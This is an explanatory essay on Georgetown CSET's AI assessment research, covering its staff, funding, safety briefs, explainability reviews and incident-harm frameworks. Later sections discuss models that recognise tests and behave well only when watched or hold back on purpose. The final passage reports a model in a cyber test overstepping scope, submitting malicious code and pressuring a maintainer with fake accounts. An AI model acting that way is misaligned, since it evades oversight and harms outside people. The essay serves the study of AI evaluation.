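# AI assessment research at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the researchers who led it

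## The research line, its agenda and its people

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its researchers study how emerging technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security, and they write mostly for decision-makers in Washington. CSET uses "AI assessment" as an umbrella term for ways of judging whether an AI system is safe and fit for use, including standards, testing, auditing, certification and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In February 2023 CSET announced a line of research under that name. Heather Frase, a senior fellow who had worked on weapons testing for 14 years, led it.

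CSET opened in early 2019 with funding from one grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder recommended $55 million over five years in January 2019, under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI. A second grant in 2021 added $42 million, and CSET put the total at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Jason Matheny, the former director of the US intelligence community's research agency, was leading the centre when Open Philanthropy described its launch. Dewey Murdick later ran it for nearly five years. Helen Toner, who had helped found the centre, succeeded Murdick on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). Toner was still interim executive director when testifying to the Senate in April 2026, but "interim" had been dropped from the title by July.

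CSET's donors have also changed. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Craig Falls and Google.org as the year's two largest donors, at $1 million or more each. Apple and NVIDIA appear lower on the list, and Open Philanthropy does not appear. So a centre that studies how to assess AI systems gets some of its money from companies that build them or supply their chips. CSET says it requires funders to respect its intellectual independence.

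### What came before the line had a name

CSET was publishing on AI failures well before 2023. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Zachary Arnold and Toner used trends in newly deployed AI and in older technologies to consider how damaging future malfunctions could be. CSET's summary describes the paper's scenarios as hypothetical but realistic. Such scenarios can show how a failure might unfold, but not how often failures happen. CSET seems to have wanted evidence of frequency too, since Georgetown University's *Research Fellow* (2021), a job advertisement that opened on 11 May, sought someone to study real AI incidents and turn them into advice on safety, testing and standards.

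Other projects also contributed to this research. Toner and the machine-learning researcher Tim G. J. Rudner had begun a series of introductory papers, "Key Concepts in AI Safety". Another brief used CSET's map of the scientific literature to find eight clusters of research on AI safety. A third project asked survey respondents to sort AI systems using several competing classification frameworks, then compared more than 1,800 of the results to see what makes a framework usable. That study bears directly on Frase's later proposal, because matching a test to the type of system requires people to agree first on what type it is.

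### The 2023 agenda

Frase (2023), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, set four aims for the new line:

- to understand AI standards, testing procedures, best practices, regulation, auditing and certification, and contribute to their development and adoption
- to describe the variety of AI products, tools, services, data and resources that affect assessment
- to work out what further infrastructure, academic research, tools or money would be needed to put assessment into practice
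- to compare assessment practice across countries, sectors and government bodies

Frase argues, as the paper's title suggests, that AI assessment needs a collection of procedures because no single one can serve for every system. AI systems do different things and produce different kinds of output, and developers build them from different data with different tools. Each of these differences affects which metric or procedure can show that a system is good enough. Frase adds that software for building AI without writing code will multiply the systems that need checking, so the collection must also handle large numbers of systems and change as the technology does.

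Her examples range from a program that diagnoses vehicle problems, through one that screens job applicants, to systems that assist the most senior government officials. A mechanic can check the diagnosis by looking at the vehicle. The screening program, however, might treat people unfairly across thousands of applications in a way that nobody could detect from any one decision.

Frase argues this from premises, without data, in a seven-page plan of work. I think her conclusion mostly still holds, though it is now a claim about deployments more than about types of software. Much AI use now runs through a few general-purpose language models, but one good test of each model may not be enough, because the same model can screen applicants in one office and diagnose engines in another. The variety Frase described is now in how the models are used.

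Frase also set a standard for assessment processes, which she called "scalable" if they are general enough to adapt to the wide range of AI systems and specific enough that their results can guide action to reduce risk. Meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. A checklist loose enough for every system tends to give its user little information about any of them, and a test that pinpoints a fault in one product may be useless for the next.

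She wrote that, judging by other transformative technologies, standards and policies for safe AI could take "potentially decades". CSET's work was meant to shorten that time and to help with near-term needs. She warned that poor or patchy assessment could allow more harmful events and also burden the economy.

The first phase had four strands, and they fared very differently.

Foundational research was meant to identify the features of AI that matter for assessment, survey the available open-source and commercial tools, and measure the gap between the two. CSET's publication lists for Frase and her colleague Mina Narayanan include no such survey. The closest publication is Narayanan's guide to frameworks for responsible AI, which helps organisations choose among guidance documents but does not inventory testing tools.

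The research on adoption started from the observation that a process can't reduce risk unless people use it. Frase planned to study how other fields adopted their standards and how organisations were handling existing AI rules. This work led to a paper on standards, produced with another think tank, and a template for organisations applying the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

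Most of the output came from the third strand, on risks and vulnerabilities. In this strand, CSET continued its work with the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harmful events involving AI. Frase and Mia Hoffmann published a framework for classifying harm in July 2023, and papers on incident reporting followed. Applying the framework was slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had CSET harm classifications by September 2024. Frase had hoped the data would support trend analysis and even forecasts of future harm, but the classified incidents, fewer than three in ten, were a weak basis for either.

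The fourth strand concerned "AI enablers", Frase's name for products that make AI easier to build, such as automated machine learning and tools that need little or no code. She wanted to know whether they came with any means of testing what they produced, which US agencies were buying them, and how much those agencies spent. This work seems to have gone no further, as neither publication list contains a study of the subject. That is a pity, because a missing safety check in one such tool affects everything its customers make with it.

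### Heather Frase

Frase trained in physics and earned a doctorate in material science at the California Institute of Technology. She then spent 14 years at the Institute for Defense Analyses supporting the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Her teams designed data collection for operational tests of major weapons systems, analysed the results and judged whether the systems were effective and suitable. Before joining CSET, she spent another eight years working in data analytics and machine learning on defence, intelligence and other federal contracts. This background shows in the agenda, which treats assessment as finding out whether a particular system will meet its user's needs and under what conditions its performance will degrade.

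It is unclear exactly when she joined CSET, but she was a senior fellow there by February 2023. The agenda is the oldest item in CSET's list of her work. CSET described her as leading its research on how best to evaluate AI systems when it announced a webinar on the agenda. While at CSET, she was also an unpaid adviser to Open Loop, a Meta project, on putting NIST's framework into practice.

She left in the summer of 2024 or shortly after. On 27 July 2024, the *AI Safety Working Group* page of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks for AI, still listed her at CSET. The paper by Paeth and colleagues, dated 24 September 2024, lists her at Veraitech (her own company) and the Responsible AI Collaborative. The July listing is weaker evidence because the page may have been out of date, but MLCommons had reorganised its list of workstream chairs since the 10 May version, so a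 long-outdated entry is less likely.

Frase has since taken on several other roles. INFORMS's *Heather Frase*, a speaker's biography, lists her as head of Veraitech, senior adviser on AI testing at Virginia Tech's National Security Institute, a lead scientist at MLCommons and a board member of the Responsible AI Collaborative. OECD's *Heather Frase* also lists her as a member of its expert group on AI incidents. Her subject has hardly changed, as the talk accompanying the INFORMS biography is about how metrics, benchmarks, red-teaming, field testing and auditing work together over a system's life.

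Her main published work from this period is AILuminate, a safety benchmark that MLCommons launched in December 2024 (AIwire, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). Frase is the second of its many authors. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), testers send prompts to an AI system to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour, evaluate the responses, and grade the system on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. The prompts cover 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, privacy, defamation and specialised advice on health or law.

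AILuminate is an industry-wide benchmark, but it is reasonably consistent with Frase's *One Size Does Not Fit All* because it covers only one kind of product and one kind of failure. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that its evaluators' judgments are uncertain and that each test is a single exchange, so a good grade is no evidence about a long conversation, let alone about a system that carries out tasks on its own. In June 2025 MLCommons (2025) announced a proof of concept in Chinese and scores for a larger set of models. By May 2026 MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* had workstreams on AI agents and on systems that handle more than text, led by people other than Frase.

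### The people who wrote for it

Frase is the only person whom CSET's public material identifies as leading the research. Several others wrote much of what readers associate with it.

Rudner is the outside academic among them, an assistant professor of statistical sciences at the University of Toronto. CSET once listed him as a non-resident fellow in AI and machine learning and now calls him an AI Fellow. His safety papers with Toner began in 2021, before the assessment line existed, and a fifth appeared in June 2024. He also co-wrote a report on military decision-making that CSET published in April 2025. He is not on the July 2026 staff list, so the fellowship may be a loose arrangement or his biography may be out of date.

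Narayanan has been the most consistently involved. She studied software engineering and public policy, and worked at the State Department on international child abduction cases before joining CSET. Her earliest listed contribution there, a comment on the second draft of NIST's framework, predates the agenda. Her later reports compare frameworks and governance proposals. The Assessment page listed her as a research analyst in June 2026, and the staff list a month later listed her as a senior research analyst.

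Hoffmann, Frase's co-author on the harm framework, continued to publish work with CSET after Frase left, including an October 2025 report on how scientists use open AI models. By June 2026 Hoffmann was a non-resident research fellow. Owen Daniels came to the subject as CSET's associate director of analysis. In May 2025 he, Hoffmann, Narayanan and Cole McFaul presented research on global patterns of AI governance at an engineering conference. That research partly addresses the international comparison in Frase's fourth aim.

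Ren Bin Lee Dixon wrote with Frase on incident reporting. Frase thanked Karson Elmgren and Christian Schoeberl, among others, for help with the agenda. Schoeberl also worked on a July 2023 study, listed by CSET, of methods for finding AI research in large collections of papers. None of the three was listed on CSET's *Our Team* page in July 2026.

### After Frase

CSET has not publicly named a successor. In late September 2026 its *Assessment* page listed Daniels, Hoffmann and Narayanan, with no one marked as lead. The June version listed only Hoffmann and Narayanan. Daniels is the most senior of the three, but his title covers analysis across the centre, so calling him the head of this research line would be a guess.

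CSET may no longer have a separate Assessment team. CSET (2023) listed Assessment among its five lines of research, and an Assessment team signed a submission to NIST in February 2024. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) drops the Assessment heading and adds "AI Governance". The report for 2025 credits a Governance team with the analysis of how AI causes harm and the comparison of governance proposals, which also appear on the website's Assessment page. Governance probably absorbed the work, and the old name remains as a label on the website. CSET as a whole has also shrunk, from 63 full-time staff in 2023 to roughly 50 resident staff in the July 2026 list.

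The recent output has moved away from testing. The newest dated report on the September page is from November 2025 and concerns governance proposals. The 2026 blog posts deal with the White House's AI policy framework and with technology competitions run by China's military. CSET has also been recruiting for a different team. Its job advertisement, *Frontier AI Research Lead*, is for someone to build a group on the most advanced general-purpose systems. The group's tasks would include making sense of conflicting evidence about what those systems can do and what risks they pose, and much of that is assessment in Frase's sense. The advertisement lists the CyberAI Project and the Foundational Research Grants program as the work the group would build on. It does not name the Assessment line, which it covers only under "other teams".

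## Concept papers and literature studies: what safety means and how it is tested

Anyone testing whether an AI system is safe must first decide which failures to look for. Rudner and Toner described the main kinds for policymakers in "Key Concepts in AI Safety", a series of five briefs. The first three, an overview and papers on adversarial examples and interpretability, were published by the end of March 2021. The fourth, on specification, followed in December 2021, and the fifth, on uncertainty, in June 2024. The briefs explain other people's research and report no new experiments, so their value depends on whether the categories help someone choose a test.

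The overview from CSET starts with a contrast to ordinary engineering. Engineers can validate an aircraft and guarantee that its chance of failure is extremely low. Nobody can do the same for machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Rudner and Toner divide the resulting safety problems into three categories:

- robustness, which is about keeping a system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings
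- assurance, which is about making it easy for human operators to analyse and understand the system
- specification, which is about matching the system's behaviour to its designer's intentions

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini had already used this division at DeepMind, according to *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. They offered it as a useful way to sort research, and one failure can belong to two of the categories. The overview also sets aside how to train operators and how to fit AI into existing networks. That is a large omission for assessment, because a system can pass every technical test and still fail when its operator hasn't been trained to use it.

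### Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

CSET's second brief gives the example of a classifier trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs, which will probably work on colour ones but can't identify a fish if its training data included none. Any competent tester would foresee that failure. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that the system gets them wrong, are harder to foresee. The changes are often too small for a person to notice.

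Such small changes can add up to a large effect. For example, a linear classifier might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and answers "dog" if the total is above zero. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0, so a picture that scored 0.5 for "dog" now scores −0.5. If the same changes went up or down at random, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. A system can therefore do well in a test with random noise and still fail against an attacker who makes changes of the same size.

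Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that a linear account explains why deep neural networks, the large models behind most modern AI, are vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors), even though the networks are not linear. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that account also suggested a defence called adversarial training, in which developers penalise errors on such inputs while the model learns. It reduced one network's error rate on one type of attack to below 20%. This was a big improvement, but it still left many errors and is not evidence about other attacks. An attacker also doesn't need access to the digital image. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign in a pattern that resembled graffiti, and a classifier read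 it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign.

### Getting a system to flag its own doubts

Some failures on strange inputs may be unavoidable, but a system would be safer if it could signal when it is likely to be wrong. Rudner and Toner (2024) discuss this problem, which researchers call uncertainty quantification, in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Frase was among those who commented on the draft.

The goal is calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that looks for disease in retinal scans. If it is calibrated, half of the scans to which it gives a 50% chance of disease do show disease. This helps a doctor, who would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance differently from one with a 30% chance, even though neither patient probably has the disease.

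Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on each of 100 cases and is right on 70. It is poorly calibrated, since it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a user who expected 10 errors gets 30. Calibration alone is not enough, because the model would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 70% confidence on every case, but this would not help the user find the 30 errors.

Models can be calibrated in the laboratory, but their calibration tends to break down under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then driven in snow in Boston. Engineers who know about the move can prepare for snow, but they can't prepare for a change nobody anticipated.

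The scores that ordinary classifiers produce are a poor guide to uncertainty. A program that reads handwritten zip codes gives each digit from 0 to 9 a score, and the ten scores must add up to one, even if the mark on the page is a squashed bug. Adding a "none of the above" option doesn't solve this, because developers have no dataset that represents everything else in the world. Rudner and Toner describe four better approaches, all with gaps.

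| Approach | How it measures doubt | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic methods | Developers train the model to report high uncertainty on examples from outside its task | The examples can't cover everything, so a retina model may still fail on images from another hospital's equipment |
| Ensembling | Several models make a prediction, and the spread of their answers is the uncertainty | The models may all make the same mistake, and training several is expensive |
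| Conformal prediction | The method gives a range with a known chance of containing the right answer, such as 95% for the day's top temperature | The guarantee holds only if the new data come from the same process as the training data |
| Bayesian inference | The model treats each of its internal numbers as a random variable | Exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks, and approximations lose the guarantee |

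Conformal prediction has the most awkward weakness, because its guarantee fails in the situations that make people want one. Rudner and Toner still think these methods help in most settings when added to normal training. They warn users not to assume that a confident answer is safe.

### Asking for the wrong thing

A system can handle every input as its developers planned and still do harm if they gave it the wrong goal. Rudner and Toner (2021) separate three levels of specification in the fourth brief of *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug promptly without breaking anything. The design specification is the mathematical stand-in that the designer writes down, perhaps a penalty for slowness and another for coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does in the real world. Training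 improves performance on the stand-in, and any gap between the stand-in and what the designer wants can cause problems.

Some of the resulting behaviour is comic. In one boat-racing video game, the AI player earned the most points by circling in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, without ever finishing the race. Engineers notice such errors early, but the authors worry more about errors that stay hidden during testing and emerge slowly or at scale. Their example is a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired before, so the tool learned to favour similar people. It marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the engineers took several months to discover this.

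One could debate whether that is a specification problem, since a data scientist might just call the training data biased. The label matters less than the ways of testing that follow from it, because the tool would have scored well on a test of how accurately it predicted Amazon's past choices. The fault was in using those choices as the target.

Rudner and Toner describe ways to convey a goal more fully, including learning from human demonstrations and feedback. In one feedback experiment, people chose which of two videos looked more like a backflip, and a simulated robot learned the move from hundreds of these judgments. None of these methods guarantees success, and Rudner and Toner knew of no widely applicable evaluation that could ensure a system's real behaviour would stay in line with its designer's wishes. They advise policymakers to ask what objective a system has and what perverse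 behaviour that objective could encourage.

### Explanations, and whether anyone tests them

Interpretability research examines how a system reaches its decisions, which is one way to catch a wrong goal before it does damage. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) treat interpretability as a means to assurance and compare a linear model with a deep neural network. A linear model that predicts salary multiplies age by one number and years of schooling by another, so anyone can see how much each extra year adds to the prediction. A deep neural network has millions or billions of such numbers, each interacting with many others, so researchers can inspect them all and still not know why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

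Even a transparent model needs careful reading, and the brief's account of the simple case is slightly too simple. Rudner and Toner write that if the number for age is much higher than the number for schooling, the model treats age as the more important factor. But importance also depends on how much each factor varies, and people's ages vary far more than their years of schooling. If each year of age adds $500 and each year of schooling adds $2,000, a 40-year difference in age and a 10-year difference in schooling both come to $20,000.

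For image classifiers, a popular tool is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the result. In the brief's examples, the model relies on the dog itself to recognise a dog, but partly on the sea to recognise a sailboat, so it might do badly with a boat on a trailer. The map doesn't show what would have changed the result, or whether the system is accurate or fair overall. The brief recommends using simpler models whenever possible.

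Four years later Rudner returned to the subject with Narayanan and Schoeberl in CSET's *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025). They reviewed research papers on the explainability or interpretability of recommendation systems, which suggest products, films or posts. They chose recommendation systems because these often come with explanations. They relied on published research because developers don't always disclose how they evaluate their products, and because the way researchers evaluate systems can influence how developers do it.

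Their first finding is that the papers disagree on what explainability is. Some define it through other principles, some through the system's technical design, some as giving a rationale for a recommendation, and some by the outcomes it should bring about. The papers also don't clearly separate explainability from interpretability. Rudner and Toner's 2021 brief likewise introduced the two words as synonyms.

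The three authors found five ways of evaluating explanations, and papers often combined several:

- case studies, which work through particular examples
- comparative evaluations, which set a system against alternatives
- parameter tuning, which varies the system's settings
- surveys, which ask people for their views
- operational evaluations, which try the system out in use

Case studies appeared in 88% of the papers, comparative evaluations in 63%, surveys in 19% and operational evaluations in 4%, according to Werner's *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* (2025).

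Narayanan and her co-authors call this a preference for testing correctness over effectiveness. A system is correct if researchers built it to their own specification, and effective if it works as intended in the real world. For a film recommender, a correctness test might check that the stated reason for a recommendation ("you like spy films") matches the data the program used, while an effectiveness test would check whether the reason helps viewers choose films they enjoy.

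Users' opinions of an explanation can differ sharply from its effect on their decisions. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment on matching papers to suitable peer reviewers, in which some participants saw highlights produced by popular explanation methods. Most of them believed the highlights helped, yet they made statistically worse decisions. One experiment with a stand-in task and stand-in users can't show how often explanations mislead people. But it does show that asking users for their opinions is a weak substitute for measuring their decisions, which is a reason to be cautious about counting even the 19% of papers with surveys.

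CSET's authors advise policymakers to invest in standards for safety evaluations and in a workforce that can judge how well those evaluations work in different contexts. This advice follows from the findings but is rather general. The findings suggest that a rule requiring "explainable" AI would let a developer pick both the definition and the test, so a useful standard would have to name the intended users and the decision the explanation is meant to improve.

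The authors say that more work is needed before anyone extends the results from this one application area to other fields. Recommendations are an unusual case, because a poor film suggestion does little harm and there is often no right answer to check against. But reviews elsewhere have found something similar. A review of more than 18,000 papers, covered in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, concluded that most explainable AI systems lack human validation. In heart medicine, where mistakes are serious, *A Review of Evaluation Approaches for Explainable AI With Applications in Cardiology* found that 43% of the studies it examined did not assess their explanations, and only 11% used clinicians as experts.

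The general finding that researchers seldom check explanations with the people who need them looks solid, but the percentages probably don't apply to other fields. They may not describe industry practice even for recommendation systems, because a company with millions of customers can try out explanations on them every day without publishing a paper.

### From what a system can do to what people do with it

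The gap between laboratory results and real use also matters for deliberate misuse. In March 2025 CSET published a short version of a framework by Josh Goldstein of CSET and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. *The PPOu Framework* responds to uncertainty about whether people are overestimating or underestimating the danger from malicious users. It separates three stages of evidence: plausibility (whether the system can do the harmful thing at all), performance (how well it can do it) and observed use (whether anyone is using it that way).

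Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows how these differ. A tester can establish plausibility by getting a chatbot to write one convincing message. A refusal is much less conclusive, since a more persistent user might succeed. A performance test could compare how many people fall for the chatbot's messages and for a human's. Even if the chatbot's messages fooled far more people, criminals might not adopt it, and writing might never have been the hard part of their work. Reports of observed use can show that misuse is happening, but only after it has occurred, and they omit cases nobody detected.

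*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) cites developers' reports that criminals were already using language models for phishing and for research on victims. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing between 2022 and 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Few criminals may have adopted the tools, or those who had may have been sending better messages rather than more of them, which a count of complaints would miss. These figures are too old to be much use for judging current models, but they show why a high score in a capability test is a poor forecast of harm by itself.

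### What has changed since 2021

When CSET began this work, AI safety was a smaller and more separate field. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system its goal from human behaviour or judgments) to find the eight clusters mentioned earlier. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it appeared nine months before ChatGPT, and keywords from that time would miss a good deal of later work on language models.

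The systems have changed even more. In December 2021 Rudner and Toner wrote that the vast majority of machine-learning systems did narrow jobs, such as detecting credit-card fraud. They concluded that the technology would suit only narrow, tightly controlled settings until researchers found better ways to convey complex goals. Without waiting for such methods, developers used human feedback, which was still fairly experimental in 2021, to turn language models into general assistants. Companies now give those models long tasks to carry out on their own. This makes the brief's question about objectives harder to answer, because part of the objective is now whatever human raters prefer, and they may prefer flattery to an unwelcome truth.

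Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test.

An example with invented rates shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases, then in a 1,000-task test there are only 100 tasks where it does not, and it misbehaves in about five of them. The measured misbehaviour rate is 0.5%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the rate there is 5%, ten times as high. The real effect may be much smaller, because a model may suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and one that has the same suspicion during ordinary work may behave equally well there.

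Rudner and Toner's categories can cover this problem only if it is split among them. The cause fits under specification, because developers who reward the good behaviour they see may get a model that behaves well when someone appears to be watching. The difference between testing and use resembles the distribution shift studied in robustness research. The remedy would come largely from assurance, because someone who can't trust a model's behaviour has to examine what is happening inside it.

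The briefs do not describe how a model might behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. They warn about faults that tests fail to reveal, but attribute them to slow effects, large scale or situations that nobody foresaw. The San Francisco car fails in Boston because of the snow, whether or not it can detect that it is being tested. If a model can recognise tests, adding more test cases of the same kind helps very little, since the model may recognise those too.

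*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, divides the subject by when checks take place. It draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how well people can audit models before release, monitor them in operation and investigate incidents afterwards. This division suits the problem of test recognition better than sorting by type of fault, because test recognition undermines audits before release most, while monitoring and investigation at least deal with real tasks.

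Goldstein and Sastry's framework needs a similar adjustment. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, so a high score in a performance test remains good evidence of what it can do. A low score is now less reliable, because a model that recognises the test might hold back. Misbehaviour during a test is still a warning, but a clean result is weaker evidence than it was in 2021.

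## Studies of real incidents: how AI causes harm and how it should be reported

If a clean test result is weak evidence that a system is safe, some of the evidence has to come from systems in use. Frase and Dixon argue in *AI Incident Collection* that people learn a lot about a system only after its release, when it can already hurt someone. They call the spread of AI a global experiment and want researchers to run an observational study alongside it. In an observational study, investigators record what happens without controlling who gets the treatment, as when doctors follow smokers and non-smokers for years.

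Unlike a study of smokers, which includes people who never fall ill, an incident collection contains only cases where something went wrong or nearly did, so researchers can't use it on its own to work out a rate of harm. Someone who knows of 50 crashes by one make of car and 10 by another can't say which is more dangerous without knowing how far each has driven. Several weaknesses in CSET's incident research stem from the lack of a comparable figure for how much AI systems are used.

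CSET took its cases from the AI Incident Database. The project began in May 2018 and opened to the public in November 2020, according to Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). The public submits media reports, which editors review and group by event. In September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) put the number of incidents at more than 1,200.

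Press reports of AI incidents leave out many details. According to the AI Incident Database, CSET's annotators recorded harm in 41 of a first batch of 100 incidents and a near miss in 15. They marked the other 44 as unclear or unknown.

### What counts as an AI harm

The year spent annotating those early cases led to the AI Harm Framework, which Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, offered as a common structure for anyone who studies incidents. An AI harm has four elements:

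- an entity, which may be a person, a group, a company, a place or a thing
- a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced
- a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of a system
- an AI system

The third element, which settles most cases, is that the harm would not have happened if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently. The AI need not be the only cause. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had failed to set its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count that as an AI harm, even though the train ran on AI. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the victim late.

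The framework lets each user define the fourth element, AI, and CSET's own definition for the database leaves out statistical and rule-based software. That definition excludes a formula for kidney function that doctors used for decades, which underestimated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people.

The framework divides harm into tangible and intangible. A third party can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. Intangible harm includes psychological harm, bias and violations of privacy, and people disagree about it more. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an annoyance, while others would say it distressed the referee or the fans. Separating the two at least keeps such disagreements from affecting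 the count of deaths and injuries.

The last distinction is whether harm has happened, nearly happened or could happen later. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate it with a self-driving car that can't detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near-miss. If the junction is empty, it is an issue, because the same fault could plausibly cause harm later.

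The car does the same thing each time, and only luck and the pedestrian's reflexes differ. An engineer deciding whether the car is safe should therefore treat the three cases as nearly equal evidence of a fault, whereas someone adding up injuries should count only one. The categories allow both uses, provided that people report the case at the empty junction, which a database built from press reports will rarely include.

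Others have taken up the classification. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which sorts cases from the same database, uses CSET's harm taxonomy.

### Six ways that AI leads to harm

Annotators eventually applied the framework to more than 200 incidents. While studying how each one unfolded, Hoffmann noticed recurring patterns and turned them into six "mechanisms", three intentional and three unintentional.

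| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | An incident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | "Nudify" apps produce sexual images of people without their consent |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system that its developer meant for something else | In 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with a tool from ElevenLabs |
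| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker exploits a weakness in the system | Investigators got ChatGPT to leak training data, including phone numbers and addresses |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or produces biased output | An Arkansas program got the hours of home care wrong for more than 19% of the disabled people it covered |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising the system do not catch or overrule its mistakes | UK officials cancelled visas after reviewers accepted a voice-recognition program's accusations of cheating |
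| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects where someone installs it | Chicago police answered emergency calls more slowly after adopting a system that listens for gunfire |

Supervision failed badly in the visa case. The program flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious, a total that should have made reviewers suspect the software. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, yet reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and called the rest questionable. Outside pressure can also discourage people from overriding a tool. US doctors who use NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, may in theory ignore the score. But in some states the police can see the data without a warrant, and doctors who fear for their licences have cut prescriptions even to patients who need them.

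CSET's annotators had not chosen the first 200 or so cases at random, so Hoffmann checked the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. She put 48 incidents in a separate category for cases that were either harm by design or misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model a system uses and she couldn't tell which mechanism applied. Several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, so the counts add up to more than 200. Most incidents came from the unintentional mechanisms.

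AI failure figured in 89 of the 200 randomly sampled incidents, so it probably figures in between 38% and 51% of the incidents in the database. That range does not apply to AI harm in the world. Hoffmann says that the database reflects the biases of journalism and probably has too much misuse and too little integration harm. She also treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. The rule is reasonable, since outsiders can't see what developers knew, but it contributes to her finding about unintentional harm.

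The random sample shows that the six categories can accommodate newer incidents, but not that a second analyst would sort them the same way. Some possible harms, such as AI's energy use or the effect of AI companions on human relationships, never occur as discrete incidents.

### Does harm depend on capability?

Hoffmann concludes from these cases that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". This matters because many policies use capability, often measured by the computing power used in training, to decide which systems need attention. Her examples include many single-purpose systems that did serious damage. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and US courts used it in bail and sentencing.

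The examples show that weak systems can do serious harm. They do not establish a weak correlation, because that would require measures of each system's capability and of how widely people use it, which the report does not have.

Suppose, for example, that 10,000 narrow systems cause 90 recorded incidents in a year and 100 highly capable systems cause 10. Narrow systems account for 90% of the incidents, but each capable system causes about 11 times as many on average. If each capable system also has a thousand times as many users, capable systems cause fewer incidents per user. Researchers can't determine from the database which of these situations is real.

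Some of her evidence even suggests the opposite. She finds that malicious misuse in the database more often involves general-purpose models than specialised ones, because a model that does many things well is easier to misuse. The Arkansas program, which calculated hours of care from answers to a questionnaire, may also well be the kind of rule-based software that CSET's 2023 taxonomy excludes. If so, it is a good example of harmful automation but a poor one for comparing weak AI with strong AI.

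A more direct challenge came after the report appeared, in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a frontier model from Anthropic. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Testers had deliberately given it internet access and run it without the cyber safeguards that accompany general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

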